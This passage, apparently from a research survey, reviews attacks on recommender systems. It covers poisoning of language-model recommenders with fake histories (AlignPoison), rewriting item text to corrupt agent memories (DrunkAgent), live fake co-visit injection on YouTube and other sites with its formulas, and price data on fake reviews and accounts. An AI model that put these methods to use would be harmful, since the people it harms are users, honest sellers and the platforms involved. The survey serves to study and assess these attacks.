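The barrier could be higher on a platform that uses a general-purpose model without further training, since the prompt has to contain all of the platform's requirements. For example, it might include a rule about delivery times that an outsider would struggle to infer from recommendation lists. The platform could also change the prompt at any time, which would make surrogates trained on earlier queries out of date.

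### Making the target follow a popular item

*AlignPoison* (October 2026) attacks recommenders whose language model reads and writes item codes instead of titles. Its attacker uses only queries and fake histories, cannot edit item text, and does not try to infer the prompt.

The platform computes each item's codes from its text or, for short videos, from images, speech and text. The first code gives the rough position of the item's embedding, and each later code refines that position. A teapot might have the codes 12-5-80, a mug 12-5-31 and a lamp 47-2-9. To recommend an item, the model generates one code at a time and keeps only the most probable partial sequences, a method called beam search. An item can drop out at the first code, before the model considers the rest.

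AlignPoison tries to make the target appear after a particular popular item, which the paper calls the trigger. For example, a seller might want the tray to appear on the lists of people who have just bought a kettle. Each fake history contains one or two lead-in items, then the trigger, then the target. IndirectAD also uses a trigger item, but its attacker chooses whichever item is easiest to promote.

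1. Query the recommender with each catalogue item and count how often every item appears in the resulting lists. These counts stand in for popularity.
2. Use the lists to assemble possible lead-ins.
3. Query the recommender with each lead-in, note the trigger's rank, and discard any lead-in after which the trigger does not appear.
4. Score the remaining lead-ins by the trigger's rank and the popularity of the lead-in items.
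5. Divide the fake histories among the lead-ins, giving more to those with higher scores.

The score multiplies the two signals because a lead-in is of little use if hardly anyone buys it, or if the people who do rarely go on to buy the trigger. On office products, the combined score raised the target's top-three hit rate by 16.6 percentage points. Rank alone raised it by 11.2 points, random lead-ins by 10.0, and popularity alone by 4.8.

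The share of fake histories that lead-in Q receives is

exp(U(Q)/α) / Σ exp(U(Q′)/α)

where U is the score and the sum runs over all remaining lead-ins. The constant α controls how evenly the attacker spreads the histories. With two lead-ins that score 0.8 and 0.3, an α of 0.5 gives the first 73% of the histories, and an α of 0.1 gives it more than 99%. In tests on office products, 0.5 worked best.

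### What the trigger and the lead-in each contribute

The next table shows how many percentage points each attack added to the target's top-ten hit rate when fake histories made up 0.5% or 1% of the training data. The targets came from the least popular fifth of each catalogue, and the triggers from the 20 most popular items.

| Fake history before the target | Industrial, 0.5% | Industrial, 1% | Office, 0.5% | Office, 1% | Short videos, 0.5% | Short videos, 1% |
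|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, no trigger | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Random items, then trigger | 19.9 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 33.5 | 11.3 | 9.8 |
| Popular items, then trigger | 22.7 | 24.0 | 11.5 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 5.8 |
| AlignPoison's lead-in, then trigger | 36.7 | 52.4 | 21.5 | 33.9 | 23.2 | 23.0 |

Placing the trigger just before the target produced much of the effect. An attacker could do this with random lead-ins and a bestseller list, without any queries. AlignPoison's lead-ins helped most with the smaller budget and on short videos, where they at least doubled the gain. On office products with the larger budget, they added only 0.4 points to the gain from random lead-ins, and random lead-ins did slightly better in the top three and top five.

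These figures are much larger than PUDA's partly because they cover only histories that end with the trigger. If 1% of a shop's customers had just bought the kettle, a gain of 36.7 points among them would put the tray on the lists of an additional 0.37% of all customers. That might still suit the seller, since kettle buyers are likely to be interested in a tea tray.

The test set may also have been small. On the industrial data, every result for popular lead-ins is a multiple of 1/75, which suggests about 75 test histories. If so, AlignPoison's 14-point lead over popular lead-ins is a difference of 10 or 11 histories.

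### What AlignPoison would require on a real platform

The fake histories are short, so the interaction budget is low. The paper lists 7,694 users for its product data. If each user counts as one history, a 0.5% budget is about 39 fake accounts with at most four purchases each, or about 155 in total, compared with PUDA's 7,100 on Beauty. If each training example counts separately, the budget is about 184 fake histories. Either budget covers all the targets together.

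Before adding the fake histories, however, the researchers had removed every user with fewer than five interactions from the product data. A platform that applied the same filter whenever it retrained would delete all the fake histories because they are too short.

On short videos, the attack gained 22.5 points with a budget of 100 queries, almost as much as the full search, and 18.4 points with 20 queries. It is unclear whether these budgets include the first pass through the catalogue, which needs one query per item. The paper acknowledges that the attack depends on sufficient query access. For a seller who has to query through real accounts, testing the lead-ins could cost more than the attack itself.

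AlignPoison also worked when the recommender used a Llama model instead of Qwen, the model in the main experiments. On short videos, it gained 18.7 points, compared with 13.6 for random lead-ins. The attacker did not have to choose a matching surrogate, because AlignPoison learns from the victim's lists.

### Recommenders with memories and images

Some experimental recommenders give each user and item a language-model agent that keeps a written memory and revises it after each interaction. In *Get the Agents Drunk*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attacked three such systems by changing only the target item's description. Their attack, DrunkAgent, adds text that promotes the item and interferes with its agent's memory updates, so that the seller's wording stays in place. They tuned this text on a local Llama 3 model, while the victim systems used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. When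 the items were CDs, the attack raised how often the target ranked first from 5% to 40% in the basic system and from 4% to 49% in the most vulnerable one. Each simulation had about 100 users, and the target competed with only nine random items, so a random ranking would have put it first 10% of the time. On a large platform, the item would first have to be among the few that the agents consider. *VirusCascade* (2026) notes that such attacks corrupt memories in isolation, and argues that the greater danger is agents passing the effects to one another.

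Multimodal recommenders combine an item's text with its image, so changing one may have little effect while the other still represents the original item. *VENOMREC* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) changes both together, moving them towards the average embedding of popular items in the same category. Its grey-box attacker knows which public models the victim builds on and controls 0.1% of users, or about 39 accounts in the clothing dataset. Across three Amazon datasets, the target reached the top 20 for 73% of users on average. On clothing, the share was 27% when the attack changed only the interactions, 56% when it added separate text and image edits, and 72% when it coordinated those edits. With five targets, the average share per target fell to 13%. The coordinated edits made little difference in one test on toys with a larger victim model, where adding the target at random positions in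 users' histories achieved 95% and the full attack 96%. The method alters the numbers that represent an image, so a real seller would still have to create a photo that produces those numbers.

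## Experiments on live services

In all the experiments described so far, researchers attacked recommenders they had trained or set up themselves. Only a few studies have tried to change the recommendations of a working commercial service. The most detailed appeared in 2013, 2017 and 2019, when many sites still recommended items largely by counting which ones people had viewed together. These studies are now dated, but they tested attacks under conditions that offline experiments leave out, such as real traffic, delayed updates and whatever defences the platforms had.

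### Adding activity to one person's history

In *Take This Personally* (2013), Xing, Meng and colleagues tried to change individual users' recommendations on YouTube and Amazon, and the order of their Google search results. When someone visits a web page that the attacker controls, the page makes their browser contact one of these services in the background, and the service records this as the person's own viewing or searching. The attack can affect only people who open the page. It is a form of profile pollution, which Yue and colleagues later simulated offline.

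At the time, YouTube suggested videos that other people had often watched along with those in a user's history. The researchers picked 100 channels at random from the 2,000 with the most subscribers, and 25 target videos from each. For each channel, they added related videos to the history of a new account and then used the account to watch 114 other videos. YouTube's suggestions included two personalized recommendations, and both were target videos in all 114 viewings for all 100 channels.

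The added videos make up a new account's entire history. For a more realistic test, Xing and colleagues recruited 22 volunteers with long YouTube histories and promoted 15 videos from one modest channel to them. Each volunteer then watched three videos of their own choice. For 14 of the 22, at least one of the promoted videos appeared among the suggestions every time. With so few volunteers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 80%, and results might differ for other channels.

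Ten volunteers shared their viewing histories, which ranged from a few hundred videos to tens of thousands. Longer histories generally gave more protection, but one account with almost 3,500 viewings still showed target videos nearly 80% of the time.

The table summarises the results on all three services. For Google, success means a web page moved up within the first page of results or onto it from a later page.

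| Service | Accounts | What the researchers promoted | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | New | Videos from 100 channels | 100% |
| YouTube | 22 volunteers | Videos from one channel | 64% |
| Amazon | New | 3,200 bestsellers | About 78% |
| Google, short-term effect | New | 2,136 web pages | 34% |
| Google, lasting effect | New | 15,979 web pages | 5.8% |
| Google, short-term effect | Ten volunteers | Pages that had moved up on new accounts | 97.1% |
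| Google, lasting effect | Ten volunteers | Pages that had moved up on new accounts | 77.8% |

Amazon based the lists in this test on the products a visitor had viewed most recently and on their latest search, so one added search could determine a whole list. The researchers used only new accounts because older activity made no difference. Popular products were easier to promote. Among 3,000 products chosen at random, those in the top 2,000 of their category by sales had at least a 50% chance of appearing after the attack added product views. The attack worked for gift cards only 5% of the time, and Amazon tended to recommend its own cards instead.

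On Google, the short-term effect ended after four searches or ten minutes. To find lasting effects, the researchers tried 25 sets of search terms for each page and kept the best, so an attacker with one attempt would probably do worse than 5.8%.

In another YouTube test, the researchers created an association between two videos instead of using an existing one. They uploaded two new videos and had a few dozen volunteers watch the first and then the second, which gave the videos 65 and 68 views. They then added the first video to the history of a new account, and YouTube made the second its top suggestion in 80 of 114 viewings.

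### Fake joint visits between items

An attacker who can create such links can also reach people who never open the attacker's web page. *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (Yang, Gong and Cai, 2017) studied the "also viewed" lists on item pages. If an attacker repeatedly visits a target item together with another item, called an anchor, the target may enter the anchor's list, where everyone who opens the anchor's page can see it.

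They assumed that sites rank items for these lists by a similarity score:

s_ij = w_ij / f(w_i, w_j)

Here w_ij is the number of joint visits to items i and j, and w_i and w_j are their total visits. According to published descriptions, YouTube used f = w_i × w_j, and Amazon's method was equivalent to f = √(w_i × w_j). Dividing by total visits favours obscure items, so YouTube excluded videos with view counts below a threshold, τ.

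Suppose an anchor has 100,000 views, and the weakest item on its list has 50,000 views and 500 joint visits with the anchor. The target has 1,000 views and no joint visits. After m fake joint visits, the target replaces the weakest item under YouTube's rule if

m / [(100,000 + m)(1,000 + m)] > 500 / [(100,000 + m) × 50,000]

The anchor's total appears on both sides and cancels, leaving m / (1,000 + m) > 0.01, or m > 10.1. So 11 joint visits are enough if the target's 1,011 views pass the threshold. The square-root rule would require 74.

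The anchor's 100,000 views do not affect this result. The target only has to share a larger fraction of its views with the anchor than the weakest listed item does, which here means more than 1%. A new video could reach that fraction with its first view, and the threshold exists to exclude such cases.

Getting the target into many lists is harder than this calculation suggests, because every fake visit also raises the target's total views. The next table repeats the example for several identical anchors, assuming each view of the target pairs it with one anchor.

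| Number of anchors | Joint visits needed per anchor | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 10 | 12 | 120 |
| 50 | 21 | 1,050 |
| 90 | 101 | 9,090 |
| 100 | Impossible | |

With 100 anchors, the target cannot share more than 1% of its views with every one of them. Yang and colleagues calculate the interactions needed for each anchor separately, so their method does not account for this limit.

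### Three levels of knowledge

To do the calculation exactly, an attacker needs the site's joint-visit counts and its threshold. Yang and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowledge.

| Level | What the attacker knows | Who would have it |
|---|---|---|
| High | All visit and joint-visit counts, and the threshold | An insider |
| Medium | Public recommendation lists and view counts | Anyone, on YouTube |
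| Low | Public recommendation lists only | Anyone, on eBay, Amazon, Yelp or LinkedIn |

At the medium level, the attacker estimates the threshold as the view count of the least popular item on any list. They use the public view counts to calculate an upper limit on the hidden similarities, then add joint visits gradually and stop when the target appears. At the low level, they also have to estimate view counts from other public information, such as the number of reviews. If the target enters a list sooner than predicted, they halve the estimate. If it hasn't appeared after the predicted number of visits, they double it.

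In a simulation with 100,000 items and 5,000 fake joint visits, the low-knowledge attacker gained almost a third as much exposure as the insider. The simulated review counts followed popularity fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.8, so the estimates might be worse on a site where few people write reviews.

### Choosing the anchors

The attacker cannot afford every anchor and wants those that will expose the target to the most visitors. Yang and colleagues write this as a constrained linear problem:

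maximise Σ a_j p_j, subject to Σ a_j m_j ≤ B, with each a_j either 0 or 1

B is the total number of joint visits the attacker can make, and m_j is the number needed for anchor j. The attacker sets a_j to 1 to use anchor j and to 0 to leave it out. p_j is the chance that a random visit goes to anchor j, which is that anchor's share of all past visits.

For example, suppose an attacker can make 30 joint visits and has four possible anchors. The anchors have 120,000, 100,000, 50,000 and 40,000 views and need 20, 11, 10 and 9 joint visits, respectively. Starting with the most popular anchor leaves 10 visits, enough for the one with 50,000 views, for a total of 170,000 views. The other three anchors together also need 30 visits but have 190,000 views. In the simulation, choosing the combination with the most total views within the budget gave the target more exposure than starting with the most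 popular anchors or picking them at random.

### Results on five services

After estimating the missing numbers for about a week, Yang and colleagues tested the attack on five websites for three weeks. On each site, they chose 20 existing items to promote and 20 to demote. One computer made the visits, and every 12 hours the program checked the results and replaced anchors that had repeatedly failed.

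| Service | Places on the list | Items collected | Lists that the average promoted item entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 9 visible | About 100,000 videos | More than 200 |
| eBay | 5 | More than 7,000 products | Fewer than on YouTube |
| Amazon | 4 | Not stated | Some, but no average stated |
| Yelp | 3 | More than 4,000 restaurants | More than 20 |
| LinkedIn | Not stated | About 1,200 people | About 15 |

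On YouTube, more than half of the chosen anchors ended up listing the target. The anchors for each target had more than 600,000 past views in total, but the study did not measure how many people later saw the target or clicked on it. The researchers chose anchors with 500 to 10,000 views because they lacked the computing power to use more popular ones.

Each target entered twice as many lists as the example above would allow. The items already on those lists may have had weaker links to the anchors than in the example, or YouTube may have counted one view as a joint visit with several videos. YouTube's actual rule may also have differed from the published one.

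The attack needed few accounts but many actions. On YouTube, the program made about 2,400 joint visits every 12 hours, or about 100,000 in three weeks. The paper does not make clear whether that total was for all 40 targets or for each one. Recommendation lists took one to two days to change after an attack, a delay that would also slow the feedback-based attacks described earlier.

On eBay, visits by registered users had much more influence than anonymous visits, so the researchers created ten accounts. Their attack succeeded for a smaller share of anchors than on YouTube. They attributed this to eBay hiding its view counts, and suggested hiding such counts as a defense. On LinkedIn, they used the accounts of five real people.

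The Amazon result covers only products that sold slowly. Amazon showed "also viewed" lists for products with fewer than about five purchases in a certain period and switched to purchase-based lists once sales increased. The researchers left out products whose lists switched. They did not try to influence the purchase-based lists because buying the products would have cost too much.

### Weaker results in 2019

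Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Manipulation on Recommender Systems through Web Injection*, tested fake joint visits again on YouTube and Yelp, and also on two Chinese services, the shopping site Taobao and the Android app store 360 App Market. They were studying attackers who tamper with unencrypted web traffic to make other people's browsers carry out the visits, but in the live tests they used their own equipment and automated programs.

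For each target, they chose one similar anchor whose list did not yet include the target, then visited the two together for a week, or for two weeks in the logged-in test on the app store. The table separates changes visible to every visitor from changes visible only to the accounts making the visits.

| Service | Target listed for every visitor | Target listed for the researchers' own accounts |
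|---|---|---|
| 360 App Market | 41 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Taobao | 15 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| YouTube | 7 of 100 | 68%, averaged over nine accounts |
| Yelp | 0 of 50 | 2 of 50 |

Only the middle column represents a promotion attack by an ordinary seller. The last column would matter if the attacker could get other people's browsers to make the visits.

The success rate on YouTube was much lower than in the earlier study, and the attack on Yelp failed completely for other visitors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that YouTube could detect some of the fake visits, but their test was also harder. Their YouTube anchors averaged 2.43 million views, above the earlier study's limit of 10,000. The seven anchors that listed the target averaged 75,700 views. The earlier test also lasted three times as long and allowed failed anchors to be replaced. Comparing the two studies therefore can't show whether YouTube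 and Yelp had improved their defences.

Likes and comments had more effect than anonymous visits. Using nine accounts, the researchers liked and commented on both videos in another 100 pairs, and 15 of the targets then appeared in the anchor's recommendation list for everyone. The researchers report no comparison with pairs they left alone. Recommendation lists change all the time, and some similar videos might have appeared on each other's lists anyway.

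### Live tests from 2022 to 2026

Later live tests mostly changed what the researchers' own accounts saw. *A Utility-Preserving Obfuscation Approach for YouTube Recommendations* (2022) describes a privacy tool that plays extra videos to hide a person's interests from YouTube, and measures the resulting change in the topics on the home page. On its scale, 0% is the ordinary variation in YouTube's recommendations, and 100% is the average difference between two unrelated users.

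The researchers replayed the viewing histories of 936 real people in fresh browsers. When extra videos made up a fifth of the history, those chosen by the tool produced a change of 87%, compared with 45% for random ones. The tool had been trained to choose videos using a surrogate model, so this is evidence that a strategy can transfer from a surrogate to a live commercial recommender.

Learning the strategy on YouTube itself would have been too slow, because building each history took more than 30 minutes. But the surrogate also needed data from YouTube. The researchers created 10,000 artificial histories and describe loading the home page 50 times for each. At those rates, they would have needed more than 5,000 hours of browsing and 500,000 page loads, a very large query budget for an outsider.

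A test on TikTok ran into the same problem. In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) designed a reinforcement-learning program that likes or skips videos to steer an account towards a topic. The full version would have needed to process thousands of videos for each topic and setting. At 30 seconds per video, 1,000 videos take more than eight hours, and TikTok sometimes stopped the program after detecting a bot or excessive watch time.

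The researchers instead used a fixed rule, under which an account liked any video on the chosen topic and skipped the rest. After about 100 videos, an account that liked pet videos had received three times as many of those videos as a control account that only scrolled. For sports, it was twice as many. Liking sad videos on any subject made no visible difference. Each experiment used one account and ran once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

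Neither test shows that an attacker could change other people's recommendations. The platform would first have to accept the fake activity, and a live test from late 2025 provides some evidence on whether platforms do. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) spent €252 on fake likes, comments, shares, views and followers for 126 of their own non-political posts on seven social networks. They identified 30,011 accounts that delivered the activity.

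Four weeks later, 43% of the fake activity was still online on X, 56% on YouTube, 79% on Facebook and all of it on Bluesky. On the Russian network VKontakte, 96% of the fake accounts disappeared, but most of their activity stayed online. Visible activity may not affect recommendations, because a platform can display a like but ignore it when ranking posts. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues did not measure whether any of the posts reached more people through recommendations.

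The low price suggests fake accounts may be less scarce than many offline studies assume. But each package contained a fixed number of likes or comments for one post, and fake profiles with chosen companion items may be harder to buy.

### How far the results apply to current systems

The studies from 2013 to 2019 show that outsiders could change live recommendations while knowing little about the systems. Yang and colleagues needed only public lists, one computer and a handful of accounts to place chosen items where strangers would see them. This worked because the sites ranked items by simple counts of visits, and published descriptions explained much of the ranking method. Anyone could also check whether the attack had worked by opening an item's page.

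An attacker gets much less of that feedback from a personal feed, because they see only the lists for their own accounts. Models that learn embeddings also have no simple equivalent of the 11 joint visits in the example, because the effect of each visit depends on how training adjusts many numbers at once. Google's researchers had described such a recommender for YouTube before the 2017 study appeared, and Yang and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether their attack would work on it.

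Sites that show related items on every product page may still resemble the older systems. The 2021 Reverse Attack study read such lists on Amazon and Airbnb but tested its fake profiles only offline. Even for these sites, the old success rates would be a poor guide, because the sites may now give less weight to anonymous visits or filter out more of them.

None of the live tests above rewrote an item's text. *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026) studies text changes against AI recommenders that read web pages, editing a page over several rounds until the recommender ranks the target first. It warns that replaying a fixed set of pages to such a model is not equivalent to testing on a live search service, where the results can change between requests. An attack like TextSimu would face the same uncertainty on a marketplace, and its published results don't include a marketplace test.

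### Why live tests are rare

A promotion attack works by changing what other people see, so a realistic live test affects people who have not agreed to take part. It can also harm sellers, because a list has a fixed number of places. On Yelp, 20 promoted restaurants each entered more than 20 lists of three, so they took more than 400 places from other businesses. The demotion tests deliberately pushed other people's items off lists.

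Yang and colleagues said they knew of no way to get their results without affecting real systems. They kept the attacks small, reported them to the companies, and confirmed that the study was exempt from review by an institutional review board, the committee that oversees research on people at US universities. But these boards mainly consider risks to the people being studied, and a restaurant that loses a place on a list may not count as a research subject.

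Zhang and colleagues used their own accounts for some tests. They did not post fake reviews on Yelp, because these could mislead customers. They wrote that the tests with likes and comments would affect only their own accounts, but during those tests 15 videos entered lists that every visitor could see.

Researchers can reduce the risk by promoting only their own posts, as Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues did, or by studying only their own feeds. Le and colleagues also skipped all advertisements to reduce their program's effect on advertisers. Studying one's own feed does not affect other users, but it cannot measure how well an attack promotes posts to them. Promoting one's own post still displaces someone else's if the attack succeeds.

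The effects of a test may also continue after it ends. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on a short-video platform that reminded people to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75%, and the change lasted for weeks after the campaign because the recommender had learned from how people behaved during the campaign. That experiment was far larger than any of the attacks above, but outside researchers have even less control over what happens after a test.

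## Records of manipulation on commercial platforms

People who manipulate recommendations for profit rarely publish their methods, so outsiders learn about them from platforms' logs, the markets that sell fake activity, and court cases. Some of these records concern search rankings, reputations or royalties instead of recommendations, but the manipulators use the same kinds of accounts, clicks and purchases that a promotion attack would need.

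### Fake clicks on Taobao

The closest match to the published attacks was recorded on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. Li, Li and colleagues described a practice they called "Ride Item's Coattails" in *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems* (2021). A group of accounts clicks on both popular products and a low-quality one, so that the recommender treats the products as related and shows the low-quality one to more shoppers. In *Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms* (2023), Yu, Wang and colleagues, some of them at Alibaba, call this a common type of fraud on Taobao and attribute it to organised groups of crowd workers.

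This is the bandwagon tactic with clicks, and it closely resembles the fake joint visits that researchers tested on YouTube and other sites in 2017. IndirectAD, the attack by Mao and colleagues, needs a surrogate model to choose the companion item, whereas the Taobao groups use popular products that anyone can find by browsing. Yu and colleagues don't mention any fraudsters who trained surrogate models or computed gradients.

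Their larger dataset links 996,090 customers to 381,611 products through about 3.1 million clicks. Experts labelled 0.62% of the clicks as fake, or about 19,000, and 3.53% as genuine. The remaining 96% have no label, so 0.62% is not an estimate of how common fake clicks are. A smaller dataset, from a competition to detect the same attack, has 2.86% labelled as fake. Yu and colleagues do not report how many shoppers saw or bought the promoted products, so it is unclear whether the attempts at manipulation worked.

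### Paid reviews on Amazon

For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021), research assistants joined Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited people to buy a product and give it five stars. Between October 2019 and June 2020, they identified about 1,500 products promoted this way. A separate count in 2020 found about 23 active groups on an average day, each with about 16,000 members and 568 new requests, although many sellers and reviewers probably belonged to several groups.

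The reviewers paid for the product on Amazon, and the seller refunded them afterwards. For about 15% of products, the seller also offered a commission, which averaged $6.24. Each fake review therefore came with a recorded purchase by a real shopper who had a history on the site. CopyAttack copies real people's histories to make its fake profiles this realistic, instead of hiring the people as these sellers did.

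He and colleagues calculate when a review pays for itself. Let P be the price, λ the seller's gross margin as a share of the price, c Amazon's commission, and t the sales tax and payment fee. Without an extra payment to the reviewer,

cost of one review = P × (1 − λ + t + c)

profit from one ordinary sale = P × (λ − c)

They use 8% for c in many categories and about 9.5% for t. For a $25 product that costs $15 to make (a 40% margin), a review costs the seller about $19 and an ordinary sale earns $8, so the review has to bring in 2.4 extra sales to break even. If the product costs $20 to make, the review has to bring in 8.1. Sellers of cheaply made goods therefore have the strongest incentive to buy reviews.

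The same reasoning suggests that demotion attacks are less attractive when they require purchases. A seller has to pay a rival the full price to leave a negative review as a verified buyer, and some of the customers the rival loses will go to sellers other than the attacker.

Weekly reviews nearly doubled after sellers started recruiting. The average weekly rating rose from about 4.3 to 4.5 stars, then fell back within two to four weeks. Estimated sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week, but sellers advertised more and cut prices at the same time, so the reviews may not have caused all of the increase.

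To isolate the reviews' effect, He and colleagues used Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in mid-March 2020. They compared 74 products whose sellers had started recruiting around then, and so gained few reviews, with products whose sellers recruited at other times. The second group's sales rank, where 1 is the bestseller, ended up about 31% lower than if it had followed the first group's trend. This figure follows from the paper's regression result. The paper reports the reduction as 45.5%, but that is how much higher the first group's rank was relative to the second's.

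Ratings and sales fell once the recruiting stopped. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when recruiting began, more than a fifth of new reviews were one-star two months after recruiting ended. The products' gains in search position lasted longer and had not substantially reversed after two months. The study by He and colleagues did not measure recommendations, but this result shows that a product can keep the higher ranking it gained from a campaign after customers have started to complain.

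The products also differed from the targets in offline experiments, which are often among the least popular items. The median product was 156 days old and had 45 reviews when its seller was first seen recruiting. Only 17 sellers started recruiting in the product's first week on Amazon.

### Fans who place songs in playlists

Real users can also coordinate without pay. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, studied how fans could promote a new song by adding it to playlists they already own. All their promotion results come from simulations. They took a million Spotify playlists from 2010 to 2017, altered some, and used the full set to train a public version of the recommender used by the streaming service Deezer.

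The recommender learns which songs tend to follow which, so the new song's position in a playlist matters. In one strategy, fans place it directly after the rarest song in each playlist. If that rare song appears in only two playlists, a single placement makes the new song follow it half the time. In another strategy, fans place the new song directly before a song that is common across their playlists, which concentrates their effort on similar contexts.

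Baumann and Mendler-Dünner report an "amplification" for each strategy:

amplification = (S(α) − S(0)) / α

Here α is the share of playlists the fans control, and S(α) is the share of other playlists for which the model recommends the song. S(0) is zero for a new song, so multiplying the amplification by α gives the song's reach. The table shows the result for the first strategy and for random placement.

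| Playlists the fans control | Reach, random position | Reach, after the rarest song |
|---|---|---|
| About 200 (0.02%) | 0% | 0.46% |
| About 1,000 (0.1%) | 0.34% | 1.64% |
| About 2,000 (0.2%) | 0.86% | 2.15% |

The results varied considerably between runs. The fans don't need access to the model or a surrogate model, but in this test they knew how often every song appeared in the training data. When they instead estimated these counts from Spotify's public stream counts in 2024, a group with 1% of playlists kept over 85% of the effect, and a group with 0.1% kept about half.

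The playlists are the only real-world record in the study. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner compared how often songs appeared in them with how often the model recommended those songs, and saw no sign that anyone was using similar strategies when Spotify collected the data.

Researchers have proposed a method for little-known artists to gain exposure, in which each fan changes a playlist by only one song. They also warn that someone who controls many playlists could use it for private gain. The training data would look much the same in both cases.

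### What fake activity costs

Markets for fake activity are a source of price data, which most attack papers lack. In *E-commerce Reputation Manipulation*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2015) monitored five websites in early 2014 where Taobao sellers hired people to make fake purchases. In two months, more than 11,000 sellers posted 219,165 tasks. Workers paid for the goods and got their money back, while sellers shipped nothing or an empty package. On average, workers accepted new tasks in less than five minutes.

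Sellers have also hired people for smaller actions. *Detecting Crowdturfing 'Add to Favorites' Activities in Online Shopping* (2018) describes workers who search for a product, click on it and add it to their favourites to improve its search position. These workers are ordinary shoppers most of the time.

More recent prices are for the first step in creating an account, usually receiving a code by text message. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index that tracks the price of this step for over 500 platforms in 197 countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. The index's website, the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index, also quotes prices for views, likes and comments from a report by NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence.

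| What the buyer gets | Price | Platform and period |
|---|---|---|
| Phone verification for one account | $0.12 | Amazon, 2024–25 |
| Phone verification for one account | $0.10 | X and Instagram, 2024–25 |
| An existing account | $0.20–0.50 | Taobao, 2014 |
| A fake purchase of physical goods | $0.68–1.08 | Taobao, 2014 |
| A purchase with a five-star review | About $19 for a $25 product with a 40% margin | Amazon, 2019–20 |
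| 90,000 views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments | €10 | Social media, 2022–23 |

The price of a fake purchase on Taobao is the worker's commission plus the cost of a delivery-tracking label. It excludes any fees that Taobao charged the seller.

Verifying 1,000 fake accounts at Amazon's average price would cost $120. On a platform with a million users, that many accounts would equal 0.1% of users, a share that the TextSimu paper calls impractically high. The real cost could be several times higher, because verifications often fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large provider's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Prices also vary by country, averaging $0.26 across platforms in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers have to show photo ID.

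When each recorded action is a purchase, the actions cost far more than the accounts. Verifying the 805 accounts PUDA used on the Beauty dataset would cost about $97. PUDA's 7,100 interactions would cost roughly $4,800 to $7,700 at the 2014 Taobao prices, and about $137,000 if each were an Amazon purchase and review like the one in the table. AlignPoison's 155 purchases would cost $105 to $167 on Taobao, or about $3,000 on Amazon. These are rough comparisons across different years and countries.

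Clicks and views cost much less than purchases. At €10 for 90,000 views, the 100,000 joint visits in the 2017 YouTube test would cost about €11, although visits that pair two videos might cost more than ordinary views.

### How often platforms and courts catch it

Taobao penalised 89 (2.2%) of the 4,109 sellers whom Xu and colleagues could identify, by resetting their reputation to zero or closing their shops. The researchers monitored the markets for only two months, so Taobao may have caught more later. But on the one market with reliable records, 57% of sellers had been posting tasks for more than 100 days.

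Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of products in the study by He and colleagues. The share of fake reviews it caught could be higher or lower, because those products also had genuine reviews and nobody outside Amazon knows which of the deleted ones were fake. Amazon does seem to have deleted fake reviews more often than genuine ones, since the deleted reviews averaged 4.65 stars and the rest 4.24.

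Amazon was also slow to delete reviews. The median time from posting to deletion was 53 days and the mean was over 100, while half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less. Most sellers had therefore finished their campaigns before Amazon deleted the reviews. Deleting a review may also leave the purchase in the recommender's training data.

Action against the markets has had mixed results. Facebook periodically deleted the review groups, but new ones soon replaced them. In April 2025, the United Kingdom became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards that supply phone verifications. After Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, sellers stopped offering verifications registered there but continued to sell those from other countries.

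Criminal cases are rarer. On 19 March 2026, Michael Smith of North Carolina pleaded guilty in a New York federal court to conspiracy to commit wire fraud for using fake accounts to collect royalties on songs made with AI. He agreed to forfeit more than $8 million, and the charge carries up to five years in prison, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m using hundreds of thousands of AI songs*. The scheme ran from 2017 to 2024 and produced as many as 661,000 streams a day (Electronic Groove, 2026).

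According to The Washington Times (2026), prosecutors said Smith spread the streams over hundreds of thousands of songs because platforms would have noticed an unusual number of streams for any one song. He could do this because every stream earned a royalty, whether or not other people heard the song. A promotion attack has to concentrate its activity on the target item, so the seven years that Smith's scheme lasted are a poor guide to how long such an attack would go unnoticed.

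### Which manipulation the records miss

Detected cases are an unrepresentative sample of manipulation. Suppose a platform has 100 manipulative sellers, of whom 80 are careless and 20 are careful. If it catches half of the careless sellers and 5% of the careful ones, its records will contain 40 careless sellers and one careful one. Anyone who studied those records would conclude that almost all manipulative sellers are careless, although a fifth of them are careful.

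The Taobao click data probably has this bias, because experts labelled most of the fake clicks by hand and could label only those they recognised. Yu and colleagues' detector found 98% of the labelled fake clicks it was tested on in the larger dataset, but that figure doesn't cover fake clicks among the 96% of clicks without labels. The labelling also counted a click as genuine if the customer or the product had no other clicks. This rule is sensible for customers, since an account needs at least two clicks to link two products, but it makes the labelled data easier to sort than ordinary traffic.

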